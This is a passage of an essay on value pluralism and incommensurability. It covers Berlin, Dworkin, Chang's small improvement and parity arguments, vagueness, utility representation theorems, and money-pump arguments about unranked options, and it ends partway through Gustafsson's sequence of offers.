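On the radical reading, values that lack a common measure cannot be compared at all. A person torn between them can only follow a preference or choose without a reason, which Berlin sometimes called "plumping". His more dramatic sentences invite this reading. In 1958 he writes of choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", and in 1988 that "We are doomed to choose". In *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Blum (2023) interprets the earlier Berlin as saying that reason cannot resolve such conflicts and that we settle them by our own preferences. Blum thinks Berlin at least partly gave up this view in his 1994 essay with the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Blum also finds the view hard to believe, because parliaments weigh liberty against equality whenever they debate economic policy, and there would be no point in arguing about such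 choices if they were all arbitrary.

The evidence better supports the moderate reading. Two claims can be "equally absolute" in the sense that neither gets its authority from the other, and one can still outweigh the other in a given case. We can be doomed to choose and still have good reasons for our choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even plumping can draw on a person's moral experience and traditions, though the person may not be aware of it.

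Even on the moderate reading, Berlin does not explain how people weigh values without a system. It is also unclear whether he thinks the weighing always ends in a verdict, which matters for whether his pluralism is compatible with a complete ordering. He comes closest to an answer when he says it is impossible "not merely in practice but in principle" to reach clear-cut and certain answers, even in a world of wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. The obvious explanation for why even these people would fail is that some questions have no answer. But "certain" refers to knowledge, so Berlin could also mean that there is an answer and that nobody, however rational, can be sure of having found it.

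### Many good things or many ultimate values

Almost everybody agrees that many different things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this non-foundational pluralism, or pluralism about the bearers of value. Value pluralism proper is foundational pluralism, the more controversial claim that no single value underlies all these goods. Berlin was a foundational pluralist, because he described ends as "equally ultimate".

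The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that many different kinds of things have value, but that there is only one value, a single property called goodness. We compare good things, on his view, by how much of it they have. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replied that there is no such property. A book can be good to read, good for teaching philosophy, or bad for children. But if someone said that some books are "just plain bad things", and meant nothing of this kind, we would not know what he was talking about.

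A monist can also explain why people want variety. Suppose a monist values painting and reading only for the pleasure they bring. If each additional hour of painting brings her a little less pleasure than the one before, an hour of reading will eventually bring her more. She would then switch to reading, and from the outside her life might look just like a pluralist's.

Some monists are harder to recognise, such as those who hold that things are valuable only because people want them. Suppose a man wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, each for its own sake, and sometimes can't choose between a bath and a doughnut. On this view he has many goods, but they are all good only because he wants them. A utility function built from his preferences could therefore have thousands of entries and still be consistent with monism. The view becomes less clearly monist when its defenders try to exclude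 foolish desires. If only well-informed desires confer value, things may be valuable because of their own qualities, and there may be many such qualities.

### Regretting the right choice

Monists can accept a long list of goods, so pluralists need an argument that these goods are not all forms of one underlying value. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker based one on regret. Blum illustrates it with a mayor who decides to build a highway through a forest to relieve her town's traffic. Even if the highway is the best choice all things considered, it seems reasonable for her to regret losing the forest. But if a man can have either ten pounds or twenty and takes the twenty, it would be strange for him to regret the ten, because he has everything the ten pounds would have given him and more. If the highway and the forest were only larger and smaller amounts of the same value, the mayor would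 have no more to regret than he does. Pluralists say her regret makes sense because the forest had a kind of value that the highway does not replace.

Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who defends monism, replied that regret can make sense even when only one value is at stake. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Bob. You should choose Bob, but then Ann gets nothing, and you can reasonably regret that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is that this sort of monist thinks only pleasure matters morally and doesn't count "Ann's pleasure" as a separate value. You may feel sorry for Ann, but Bob's ten units make up for everything of moral value that you lost. Blum adds that regretting that you could not help both people is different from regretting your choice, and that Hurka's example explains only the first kind of regret.

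Hurka also replies that a single value can come in different qualities. The pleasure of a lifetime's achievement is unlike the pleasure of eating ice cream, so a person who gives up one for the other misses a distinct form of pleasure and can regret it. This explains the regret, but Hurka then needs to explain why these are two qualities of one value rather than two values. Without that explanation, his monism is hard to distinguish from pluralism.

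Other monists treat the regret as a mistake. Ole Martin Moen suggests that emotional attachment explains why we regret losing the smaller good even when we have secured the larger one. Blum answers that an onlooker with no attachment to the forest would still think the mayor had something to regret. This is probably true of most onlookers, but a monist could reply that they picked up the habit of regretting such losses from cases in which they were attached.

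Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of what Berlin believed. The mayor might know exactly how much better the highway is and still regret the forest. Her regret is evidence that there are several ultimate values and that they conflict, but not evidence that they lack a common measure.

### Could the values fit together after all?

Blum lists the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin among the few recent defenders of monism. Dworkin's fullest statement of the view is *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). The title alludes to a line of ancient Greek verse that Berlin had made famous, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Dworkin argues that liberty, equality and other values support one another once we understand each properly, which makes him a monist of Condorcet's sort. He does not reduce them to one master value.

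Berlin defines political liberty as the absence of interference by other people. On that definition, a law against murder reduces liberty, so liberty and safety immediately conflict. Dworkin asks whether a man loses anything of value when the law stops him from killing his critics. If he does not, Berlin's definition does not describe the liberty we have reason to care about. Dworkin proposes that this liberty is the freedom to do as you wish with what is rightfully yours, as long as you respect the rights of others. A fair tax would then take away none of your liberty, because the money was not rightfully yours. One of Berlin's favourite conflicts, between liberty and equality, would disappear. Dworkin also denies that hard choices show that there is no right answer. Someone who cannot decide is uncertain, and the claim that no right answer exists needs a separate argument.

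Berlin had objected to definitions of this kind half a century earlier. "Everything is what it is," he wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, "liberty is liberty, not equality or fairness". He said he should be ready to give up some of his freedom to relieve other people's misery, and would rightly feel guilty if he never were. But he would still lose freedom, since "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed".

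A pluralist can agree with Dworkin that the freedom to murder is worthless without agreeing that every freedom a just law removes is worthless. A family that has to leave its farm for a reservoir may be fairly compensated and have none of its rights violated, but it has still lost its say over where it lives. Berlin thought we could end such conflicts for good only by changing our values so much that we had in effect abandoned them. Dworkin would answer that he is working out what the values were all along, rather than changing them.

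Neither Dworkin nor Berlin can settle the dispute by definition. Dworkin has to make his case one value at a time, and Berlin is not entitled to assume that the definitions that produce conflicts are the right ones. Dworkin's method is most persuasive for political ideals such as liberty, whose meaning people already dispute. It is less persuasive for Berlin's artist, whose family suffers for his masterpiece, because it is hard to see how a better understanding of art or family life could show that his children had lost nothing.

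### The charge of relativism

The claim that there are many ultimate values and no common measure can seem to imply that no value is better than any other. The philosopher Leo Strauss and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano both accused Berlin of relativism, and he had given such critics some reason to do so. He ended *Two Concepts of Liberty* by praising the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that a civilised person realises the "relative validity" of his convictions but still stands by them.

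Berlin denied that his pluralism was a form of relativism. A relativist, as he understood the word, treats moral differences like differences of taste, such as whether to take milk in coffee. In the passage that Shunya reprints, he applies the same attitude to morals ("I am in favor of kindness and you prefer concentration camps") and rejects it. He held that human nature limits what can count as a value. An ultimate value has to be something we could imagine a person choosing as an end while remaining someone we could understand. In his letter to Parekh, Berlin imagines creatures whose only aim is to destroy everything blue, with no myth, code or expected pleasure behind it, and says he could not regard them as human. He thought the Nazis, by contrast, were intelligible because they acted on false beliefs about "sub-men". He could understand their choices and still condemn them without reservation.

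This answer depends too heavily on understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that I can understand that you like milk in your coffee without having any reason to like it myself, so a relativist about morals can understand other people too. Berlin needs a more demanding kind of understanding, in which the other person's value also matters to me. Someone who would never leave his family to paint, as Gauguin did, may still feel that he has a reason to pursue art, though he has chosen to put it second.

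Berlin called his position "objective pluralism", yet he told Parekh that values are not "out there" and that ends are ends only if people choose them. The word "objective" therefore does not settle what he meant, but he seems to mean that some values are so widely shared, and so bound up with being human, that we could not communicate with anyone who denied them. If so, he can answer relativists on slavery and ritual murder, which he thought the shared values condemn. He has less to say about a value that many people understand but only some accept.

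The political theorist Steven Lukes separates the two views more clearly. Relativists, he suggests, remove moral conflict by assigning different values to different people: "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". Pluralists hold that the competing values often bind everyone, so the conflict is real for both sides. Berlin never quite drew the distinction this way, though he tended toward it in his later writings. The relativist's approach works only between people who hold different values, so it can't help a judge who cares about both justice and mercy decide how to sentence a thief.

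## When are two goods incommensurable?

Suppose a judge who cares about both justice and mercy has to sentence a thief. Berlin would call the two values incommensurable, but philosophers have used that word for several different situations. If the judge only lacks a unit for measuring justice against mercy, one sentence may still be clearly better than another. If no ranking of the possible sentences exists, none of them is best. And if the smallest amount of justice outweighs any amount of mercy, she doesn't need to weigh the two because justice always takes priority.

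### What the word covers

The oldest idea of incommensurability is that two things lack a common unit, as the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. The Pythagoreans of ancient Greece discovered that this is true of a square's side and its diagonal. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. The diagonal is still clearly longer. Values can be like this too. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang compares achieving a lifetime's goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does much more to make a life go well, but it is hard to believe that it is 9.23 units better.

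Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use the word in a stronger sense. They call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* follows this usage.

Some writers also use "incommensurable" for what James Griffin calls trumping, in which even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Perhaps no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of a little finger. In a weaker version, which Griffin calls discontinuity, only a large enough amount of one value outranks every amount of the other. Trumping is nearly the opposite of having no ranking, since the trumping value ranks higher in every conflict.

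Trumping may be rarer than it looks. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works only 16, partly so that she can dine well. The doctor has not misjudged what lives are worth, even though a human life seems to matter more than any number of good meals.

Raz observes that someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will typically be indignant. He holds that companionship and money are unranked, and that believing this is part of being able to have companions. Although the case looks like trumping, he rejects that reading because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Chang replies that the case is too lopsided. People who would never sell a friendship would happily give up money for one, whereas two unranked options are unranked in both directions. Her reply shows that indignation at an offer is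 poor evidence of a missing ranking.

### Values and options

People usually choose between options that each contain some liberty and some equality, such as two tax laws or two school systems, rather than between the abstract values themselves. These options can be ranked even if the values have no common unit. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which two societies are alike except that the citizens of one have much more liberty and the citizens of the other have very slightly more equality. The society with more liberty is better.

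Boot concludes that a missing unit leaves options unranked only if it is also true that neither value is definitely more important than the other and that the options differ significantly in both. His main example is a health service that can afford to treat 500 of the 1,000 patients with a disease. Half the patients have a severe form and need the treatment more, but each would gain the equivalent of only one year in full health. The others have a milder form and would gain two years each. Treating the milder cases produces 1,000 healthy years instead of 500, while treating the severe cases helps the people in greatest need. Boot argues that neither policy is better and that they are not equally good. He acknowledges that meeting his conditions does not prove this, because the policies might have a ranking that is hard to see.

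Goods must also be compared in some respect, which Chang calls a "covering consideration". There may be no ranking of two careers by how well they would make a life go, even though one plainly offers more financial security. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows that a covering consideration may be just a list. "Goodness as a career", for example, might stand only for salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family life.

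### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so the obvious thought is that they are equally good. To test this, suppose that the legal career paid $1,000 a year more. Chang calls the reasoning that follows the small improvement argument:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
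2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good, and they are unranked.

The conclusion follows because, if the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career, so it would also be better than the musical career, which premise 3 rules out. By contrast, two identical tins of soup at the same price are equally good buys, so taking a penny off one makes it the better buy.

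Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. Someone might object that more money makes the job a better *legal* career, rather than a better career. Chang avoids this objection by comparing two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law, and adding the money to one of them.

The case for premise 3 is much like the case for premise 1. Each career has many advantages that the other lacks, and $1,000 hardly changes that. If those advantages made neither career better than the other before, it is hard to see why $1,000 would make one better now.

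Most of the dispute is about premise 1. Anyone who accepts it is claiming that neither career *is* better, which is a stronger claim than that they cannot tell which is better.

### Explanations that leave the careers unranked

Raz accepts the argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. His view is attractive because he takes people's judgments about such cases at face value and adds nothing to them. He holds that the person still has grounds for choosing, since there are good reasons for each career and these justify choosing either.

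Raz's view is harder to believe when we consider similar cases. The lawyer's career is clearly better than that of a clarinettist who plays badly and hardly ever finds work. Suppose we improve the clarinettist's career a little at a time until it is as successful as the one in Raz's example. On his view, one of these small improvements would have to make the two careers impossible to compare.

In her chaining argument, Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same. The last is Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable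 if they were comparable before. Mozart must then be comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and so on back to Michelangelo. Since Mozart is not more, less or equally creative compared with Michelangelo, some fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity, or being on a par.

This would be a contradiction if "comparable" meant better, worse or equally good. Chang answers with a story about a fisherman who thinks that one of any two comparable things must be better than the other. He is baffled when a neighbour tells him that their two fish are equally good, because he has overlooked that relation. Philosophers who recognise only three relations may likewise have overlooked a fourth, being on a par. On her account, two things that are on a par differ in value by some amount, but the difference favours neither of them.

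The chaining argument depends on a principle that has exceptions, as Chang herself shows. Suppose we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's, so we call one outcome better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. An outcome that gives Ann 10 and Bob 9 is then incomparable with one that gives Ann 9 and Bob 10. If we raise Ann's 9 to 10, the second outcome becomes better than the first, so a small change in one respect has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases in which we can balance the different respects against one another. This restriction considerably weakens her argument, because a follower of Raz can reply that nobody can balance the rewards of law against the rewards of music, which is exactly why the careers are incomparable.

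Derek Parfit proposed a less radical change. He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit explained this by saying that the First Poet and the Novelist are *imprecisely* equal, and he thought that many comparisons are like this. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) quotes a passage in which he considers two painful ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity. No scale fixes how much length counts against intensity, so there is no precise truth about which ordeal is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that such imprecision comes from vague concepts or lack of knowledge, and held that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

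Parfit can explain why we compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a novelist. But imprecise equality, unlike ordinary equality, is not transitive. The First Poet may be imprecisely equal to the Novelist, and the Novelist to the Second Poet, even though the Second Poet is better than the First. Chang argues that Parfit has really described a fourth relation and should call it parity. Boot rejects both labels because he thinks they hide the fact that such options are not equal in any sense, even a rough one.

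A complete ordering will misdescribe the careers whether they are incomparable, on a par or imprecisely equal.

### Explanations that restore a ranking

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Careers are complicated, and very different things are hard to compare, so people would find Raz's choice baffling even if it had a right answer. On this view, which Donald Regan has defended, premise 1 rests on confusing "I can't see that either is better" with "neither is better".

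Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a cup of sharp, pungent coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that one drink tastes better to you but you could never know it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may fade while you drink the tea, so Chang offers a choice between two dresses that you can see side by side.

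A defender of hidden rankings could concede the cases of drinks and dresses but not careers, where nobody has the same authority. Chang's second version of the argument does not rely on judging any particular pair. It begins with a legal career that pays so well that it is better than the musical career. If the salary falls a dollar at a time, the legal career eventually becomes worse. Chang assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, so at least one legal career in the series must be neither better nor worse than the musical career. It cannot be exactly as good either, because adding 50 cents to the salary would then make it better than the musical career, and taking away 50 cents would make it worse. Those two versions are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption.

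People who believe in a hidden ranking have to reject the assumption about the dollar. They must hold that the legal career becomes as good as the musical one at an exact salary, to the cent, even if nobody could ever discover that salary.

That is about as hard to accept as an exact number of hairs separating the bald from everyone else, and the similarity suggests a different explanation. "Bald" is vague. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and counting the hairs of the men in between would not settle the matter. "Better" may be vague too, with Raz's careers as a borderline case. An extra $1,000 would then fail to put the legal career ahead for the same reason that one extra hair fails to settle whether a balding man is bald. This explanation needs no new relation of value, and almost everybody already accepts that words like "better" are vague.

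The economist and philosopher John Broome argued further that vagueness leaves no room for truly unranked options. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle:

*If it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.*

Suppose that legal careers within a range of salaries are truly unranked against the musical career, and that the top of this range is blurred. For a legal career in the blurred part, it is false that the musical career is better, and neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the collapsing principle, the legal career is then better, so it is not in the blurred part. Any range of unranked careers would therefore need sharp edges, which is hard to believe. Broome concluded that there is no such range, only a borderline area.

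Several philosophers have attacked the principle. Dorr and colleagues imagine a bronze statue to which somebody is soldering a bronze crown. Halfway through the job, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is definitely false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue *is* heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So the statue would have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson derives a contradiction from the principle and any borderline case.

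The vagueness explanation does not need the principle, however. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the explanation on other grounds, as does Broome's later essay *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, though Broome calls two of his three arguments there inconclusive. The claim that vagueness *excludes* unranked options does fail if the principle does. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) constructs a formal model that allows both vagueness and unranked options.

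Chang has a more direct objection. If Jack has to sort people into bald and not bald, and Herbert is a borderline case, Jack can reasonably toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other group, she and Jack do not really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and they could not properly settle the question by tossing a coin. The cases do differ, but this may only show that vague words matter more to us when they express values. Chang also concedes that there could be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always stay open to argument.

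Vagueness restores a complete ordering only in a limited sense. On a common account, every acceptable way of making "better" precise ranks the two careers, but some put law first and others put music first, and neither ranking is uniquely correct.

Dorr and colleagues also think that hard cases are borderline cases, but their main argument comes from the logic of comparison. They defend a principle they call Comparability, which implies that if we can assess two things for goodness at all, at least one of them is as good as the other. They think the principle holds for every comparative word, from "healthier" to "funnier". Part of their evidence is that almost anyone who is told "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" will infer that Kyle's is better. If neither paper were as good as the other, the premise would be true and the conclusion false.

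They also argue from the equally safe-sounding principle that a good career is better than one that is not good. So two unranked careers must either both be good or both fail to be good. In Raz's example, the musical career is unranked against two legal careers whose salaries differ by $1,000. If this can happen at one salary, it can presumably happen at any salary, given a suitable musical career. A long chain of unranked pairs would then connect a superb legal career with a miserable one. Since the superb career is good, every career in the chain would have to be good, including the miserable one. Someone who believes in unranked careers could say that the chain breaks at the line between good and not good, but it is hard to see why difficult comparisons should become easy just there.

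Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to the arguments from this principle and maintains that unranked options are possible. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw controversial conclusions from Comparability in a companion paper, but they themselves grant that a reader who finds those conclusions unbelievable may take them as reasons to reject Comparability.

Some phrases do seem to break the rule. Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying *and* entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues answer that such a phrase joins two comparisons and is not a genuine comparative. Someone who thinks some careers can't be ranked might reply that "good as a career" also joins several comparisons, if it only stands for a list of things that matter. But a book that is more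 entertaining than another and equally edifying is not *more edifying and entertaining*, because it is ahead in only one respect. If "better" worked this way, a legal career that paid $1,000 more and was otherwise the same would not be better than the original, and premise 2 of the small improvement argument would be false.

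## Can a single utility function represent plural values?

If the careers in Raz's example are unranked, no single utility function can represent how they compare. But many conflicts between values end in a ranking. Someone with a dozen ultimate values who ranks all her options can still have a utility function.

### When every option has a place

Suppose a woman with a free Saturday could visit a sick friend, go to a concert, study Greek or lie on a beach. She values friendship, beauty, knowledge and pleasure for their own sakes and doesn't think any of them reduces to another. She ranks the visit first, the concert and the Greek tied for second, and the beach last. We can turn this ranking into a utility function by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The visit scores 4, the concert and the Greek score 3 each, and the beach scores 1.

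This recipe works for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is also at least as good as everything A is at least as good as, so B cannot score lower. If B is strictly better, it scores higher, because its total includes B itself and A's does not. The ranking must be complete because the recipe scores every option, so it would compare even two options that the ranking leaves unranked.

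The recipe doesn't depend on how she reached her ranking. She may have followed a formula, or she may have weighed each pair separately, as people do on the moderate reading of Berlin, without finding a rule that covers them all. In the second case, her utility function is just a list of her verdicts with numbers attached.

### Adding chance

These scores stop being useful when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose she can buy a concert ticket now or wait for the train to her friend's town. The train has a 50% chance of being cancelled, which would leave her only the beach. On her scores, waiting is worth (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, which is less than the concert's 3. But scores of 10, 3, 3 and 1 would represent her ranking just as well, and on those scores waiting is worth 5.5. So we can't tell whether she should wait from her ranking of the four options alone.

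In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. As Elliott Thornley (2023) states it in *There are no coherence theorems*, a person's preferences match the maximising of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two are:

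- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance *p* of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

When all four hold, there is a function *u* such that she finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

Σ *p*ₓ(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*ᵧ(*o*) *u*(*o*),

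where *p*ₓ(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X. Independence and continuity fix the distances between the numbers, so that only the zero and the unit remain free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If our traveller's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can no longer swap her 4 for a 10, because at most one of those numbers fits what she would do about the train.

A pluralist may suspect that independence leaves no room for fairness. Suppose a mother has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Bob. She slightly prefers giving it to Ann, who likes the music a little more, but she thinks it best to toss a coin. Let X and Z both be "Ann gets the ticket", Y be "Bob gets the ticket", and *p* be one half. Mixing X with Z gives Ann the ticket for certain, and mixing Y with Z is the coin toss. Since the mother prefers X to Y, independence requires her to prefer giving Ann the ticket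 to tossing the coin.

The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann wins a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the ticket because her mother chose her", and if we list them separately, the mother's preferences no longer break the axiom. But if we could split outcomes at will, no behaviour would break any axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The mother can rationally care about fairness, so she may count her outcomes as different. She still has a utility function, but it needs an extra entry for fairness.

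### Why the number is not another value

Representing the pluralist's choices as maximizing expected utility doesn't make her a monist, because expected utility isn't what she aims at. The visit gets the highest number because she prefers it, and she prefers it because she cares about her friend.

The free choice of unit supports the same conclusion. If we double all her utility numbers, they still represent the same preferences and her Saturday is no better, whereas doubling her pleasure or her knowledge of Greek would be a real change.

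Goods can share a scale without being interchangeable. The mayor in Blum's example regretted the forest she gave up for a highway, but she could still have given the highway the higher number. Chang similarly argues that we can compare two goods even if they have no value in common, contrary to what some philosophers assume.

Believing in only one value does not guarantee a utility function either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If there is no fact about how much extra quantity makes up for a given loss of quality, even someone who cares only about pleasure will have unranked options.

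### A value that always comes first

Suppose a man gives liberty strict priority over comfort, so that comfort matters only between options with equal liberty. His ranking is transitive, and it is complete because any two options differ in liberty, differ only in comfort, or match on both. If liberty comes in whole units from 0 to 10 and comfort in whole units from 0 to 99, the function 100 × liberty + comfort represents his ranking exactly. Each unit of liberty adds 100 and comfort can add at most 99, so no gain in comfort can make up for losing a unit of liberty.

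If liberty and comfort can take any value on a continuous scale, neither this function nor any other can represent the ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. His example shows that a ranking can be complete and transitive without having a utility function.

The proof is by contradiction, so suppose that such a function *u* exists. Let liberty and comfort each run from 0 to 1, and take any level of liberty *x*. At that level, full comfort is better than no comfort, so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0), and there is an interval between the two numbers. Now take a higher level of liberty, *y*. Even with no comfort, *y* is better than *x* with full comfort, so *u*(*y*, 0) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1). The interval for *y* therefore lies entirely above the interval for *x*. Every level of liberty has its own interval, and no two overlap.

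There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can pick one from each interval, which gives each level of liberty its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. There are therefore too few fractions for each level to have its own, so the function *u* cannot exist.

We can still write the man's ranking as a pair of numbers, provided we always compare liberty first, but no single number can replace the pair.

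Once chance is involved, a man who puts liberty first can violate continuity even with only three outcomes: a little more liberty (X), a lifetime of comfort (Y) and neither (Z). He prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so continuity requires some lottery between X and Z to be worse than Y. If he extends his priority to lotteries, no such lottery exists, because he would give up the lifetime of comfort for any chance of the extra liberty, even one in a billion. Few people who say that liberty comes first would go that far. But it is hard to show that he is irrational, and Gustafsson, who argues for all four axioms, admits that his argument for continuity is the weakest.

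Berlin did not give liberty such priority, so Debreu's result does not show that no utility function can represent the values Berlin described. The more serious obstacle is that some options may be unranked.

### Several functions for one ranking

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries. He thought that completeness was perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms, even as a standard for ideal reasoners.

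One function can still agree with an incomplete ranking by giving the higher number to the better option wherever one option is better. But it also gives numbers to unranked options, so the function alone doesn't show which pairs are unranked. A set of functions keeps this information. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. Two options are unranked when some functions give the first a higher number and others give the second a higher number.

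We can apply this to Raz's lawyer and clarinettist. Suppose we score each career out of ten for security and for fulfilment, and that it is reasonable to give security either 0.6 or 0.4 of the weight.

| Career | Security | Fulfilment | Total, weights 0.6 / 0.4 | Total, weights 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Improved lawyer | 8.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Clarinettist | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

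Both functions rank the improved legal career above the original, so the improved one is better. One function ranks both legal careers above the musical career and the other ranks both below it, so neither legal career is ranked against the musical one. This is the pattern in the small improvement argument, and no single function can produce it.

The ranking has a gap only when the legal career's security falls within a certain range. Both functions would favour music if that security fell to 6⅓ or below, and both would favour law if it could rise to 10.5. Adding a third function with equal weights would not change the ranking, because an average of the two functions must agree with them wherever they agree with each other.

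Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that the method is general. If someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, some set of utility functions represents them. The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones, and it establishes how far the set is unique. The mathematics needed some care. Aumann (1964) had to correct one of his earlier theorems, which was false as stated but holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the ranking, as our two do.

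A set of functions can give definite advice about risk even when it can't rank the careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a problem from Caspar Hare. Suppose one coin toss gives you the improved legal career on heads and an equally improved musical career, with fulfilment of 8.5, on tails. Another gives you the original musical career on heads and the original legal one on tails. However the coin lands, you are comparing law with music, so the first toss never gives you a better career than the second would have. But both functions give the first toss an average of 5.75 and the second an average of 5.5. Hare agrees that you should take the first, which seems right because each toss gives you an even chance of law or music and the first offers better versions of both.

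The method has drawbacks, however. It replaces one exact set of weights with exact limits on the weights, and it is hard to say why 0.6 should be reasonable and 0.61 not. It also still assumes that preferences are transitive, which is not always true of people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment in which choices violated completeness and transitivity together, while the usual models allow for only one of these violations at a time.

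### Can unranked options cost you money?

Someone with two utility functions may face a choice in which no option is best. Economists distinguish optimisation, which permits an option only if it is at least as good as every other, from maximisation, which permits any option that no other option beats. Maximisation rules out the original legal career, which the improved one beats, and permits either of the others. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise conclude that arguments like the small improvement argument need not make rational choice impossible.

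The worry is about what happens over several choices. Suppose a woman with the table's preferences is offered the improved legal career. She may agree to swap it for the musical career, since neither is better. She may then agree to swap the musical career for the original legal career, since again neither is better. She ends up with a career that is worse, on both her functions, than the one she was first offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems to suit her concerns.

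This pair of trades comes from Chang, and Gustafsson agrees that it makes a poor money pump, since nothing compels the woman to accept the second swap. He also thinks she can protect herself by being cautious. If she knows both swaps will be offered, she can see that the first might lead to something worse than what she has and cannot lead to anything she prefers, so she should turn it down.

Gustafsson's main argument turns this caution against her. Suppose she has a legal career and knows that she will get the following offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

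1. She can pay £100 to keep the legal career and hear no more offers.
2. She can pay £200 to keep the legal career and hear no more offers.
3. She can swap to the musical career free of charge and hear no more offers.
4. She can swap to the musical career and pay £100, or keep the legal career for nothing.

The fees are too small to settle whether law or music is better. If she refuses everything, she keeps her career and her money. To see what she will do, Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer:

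- At the fourth offer, neither option is better, so she might take either.
- At the third offer, refusing might leave her with music and a £100 bill, which is worse than music for nothing. It could also leave her with law, but she doesn't prefer law to music. If she is cautious, she accepts.
- At the second offer, she knows that refusing will lead to music for nothing. Law with a £200 bill is neither better nor worse than that, so she might take either.
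- At the first offer, refusing might leave her with law and a £200 bill, which is worse than law and a £100 bill. It could also lead to music, but she doesn't prefer that. If she is cautious, she accepts.

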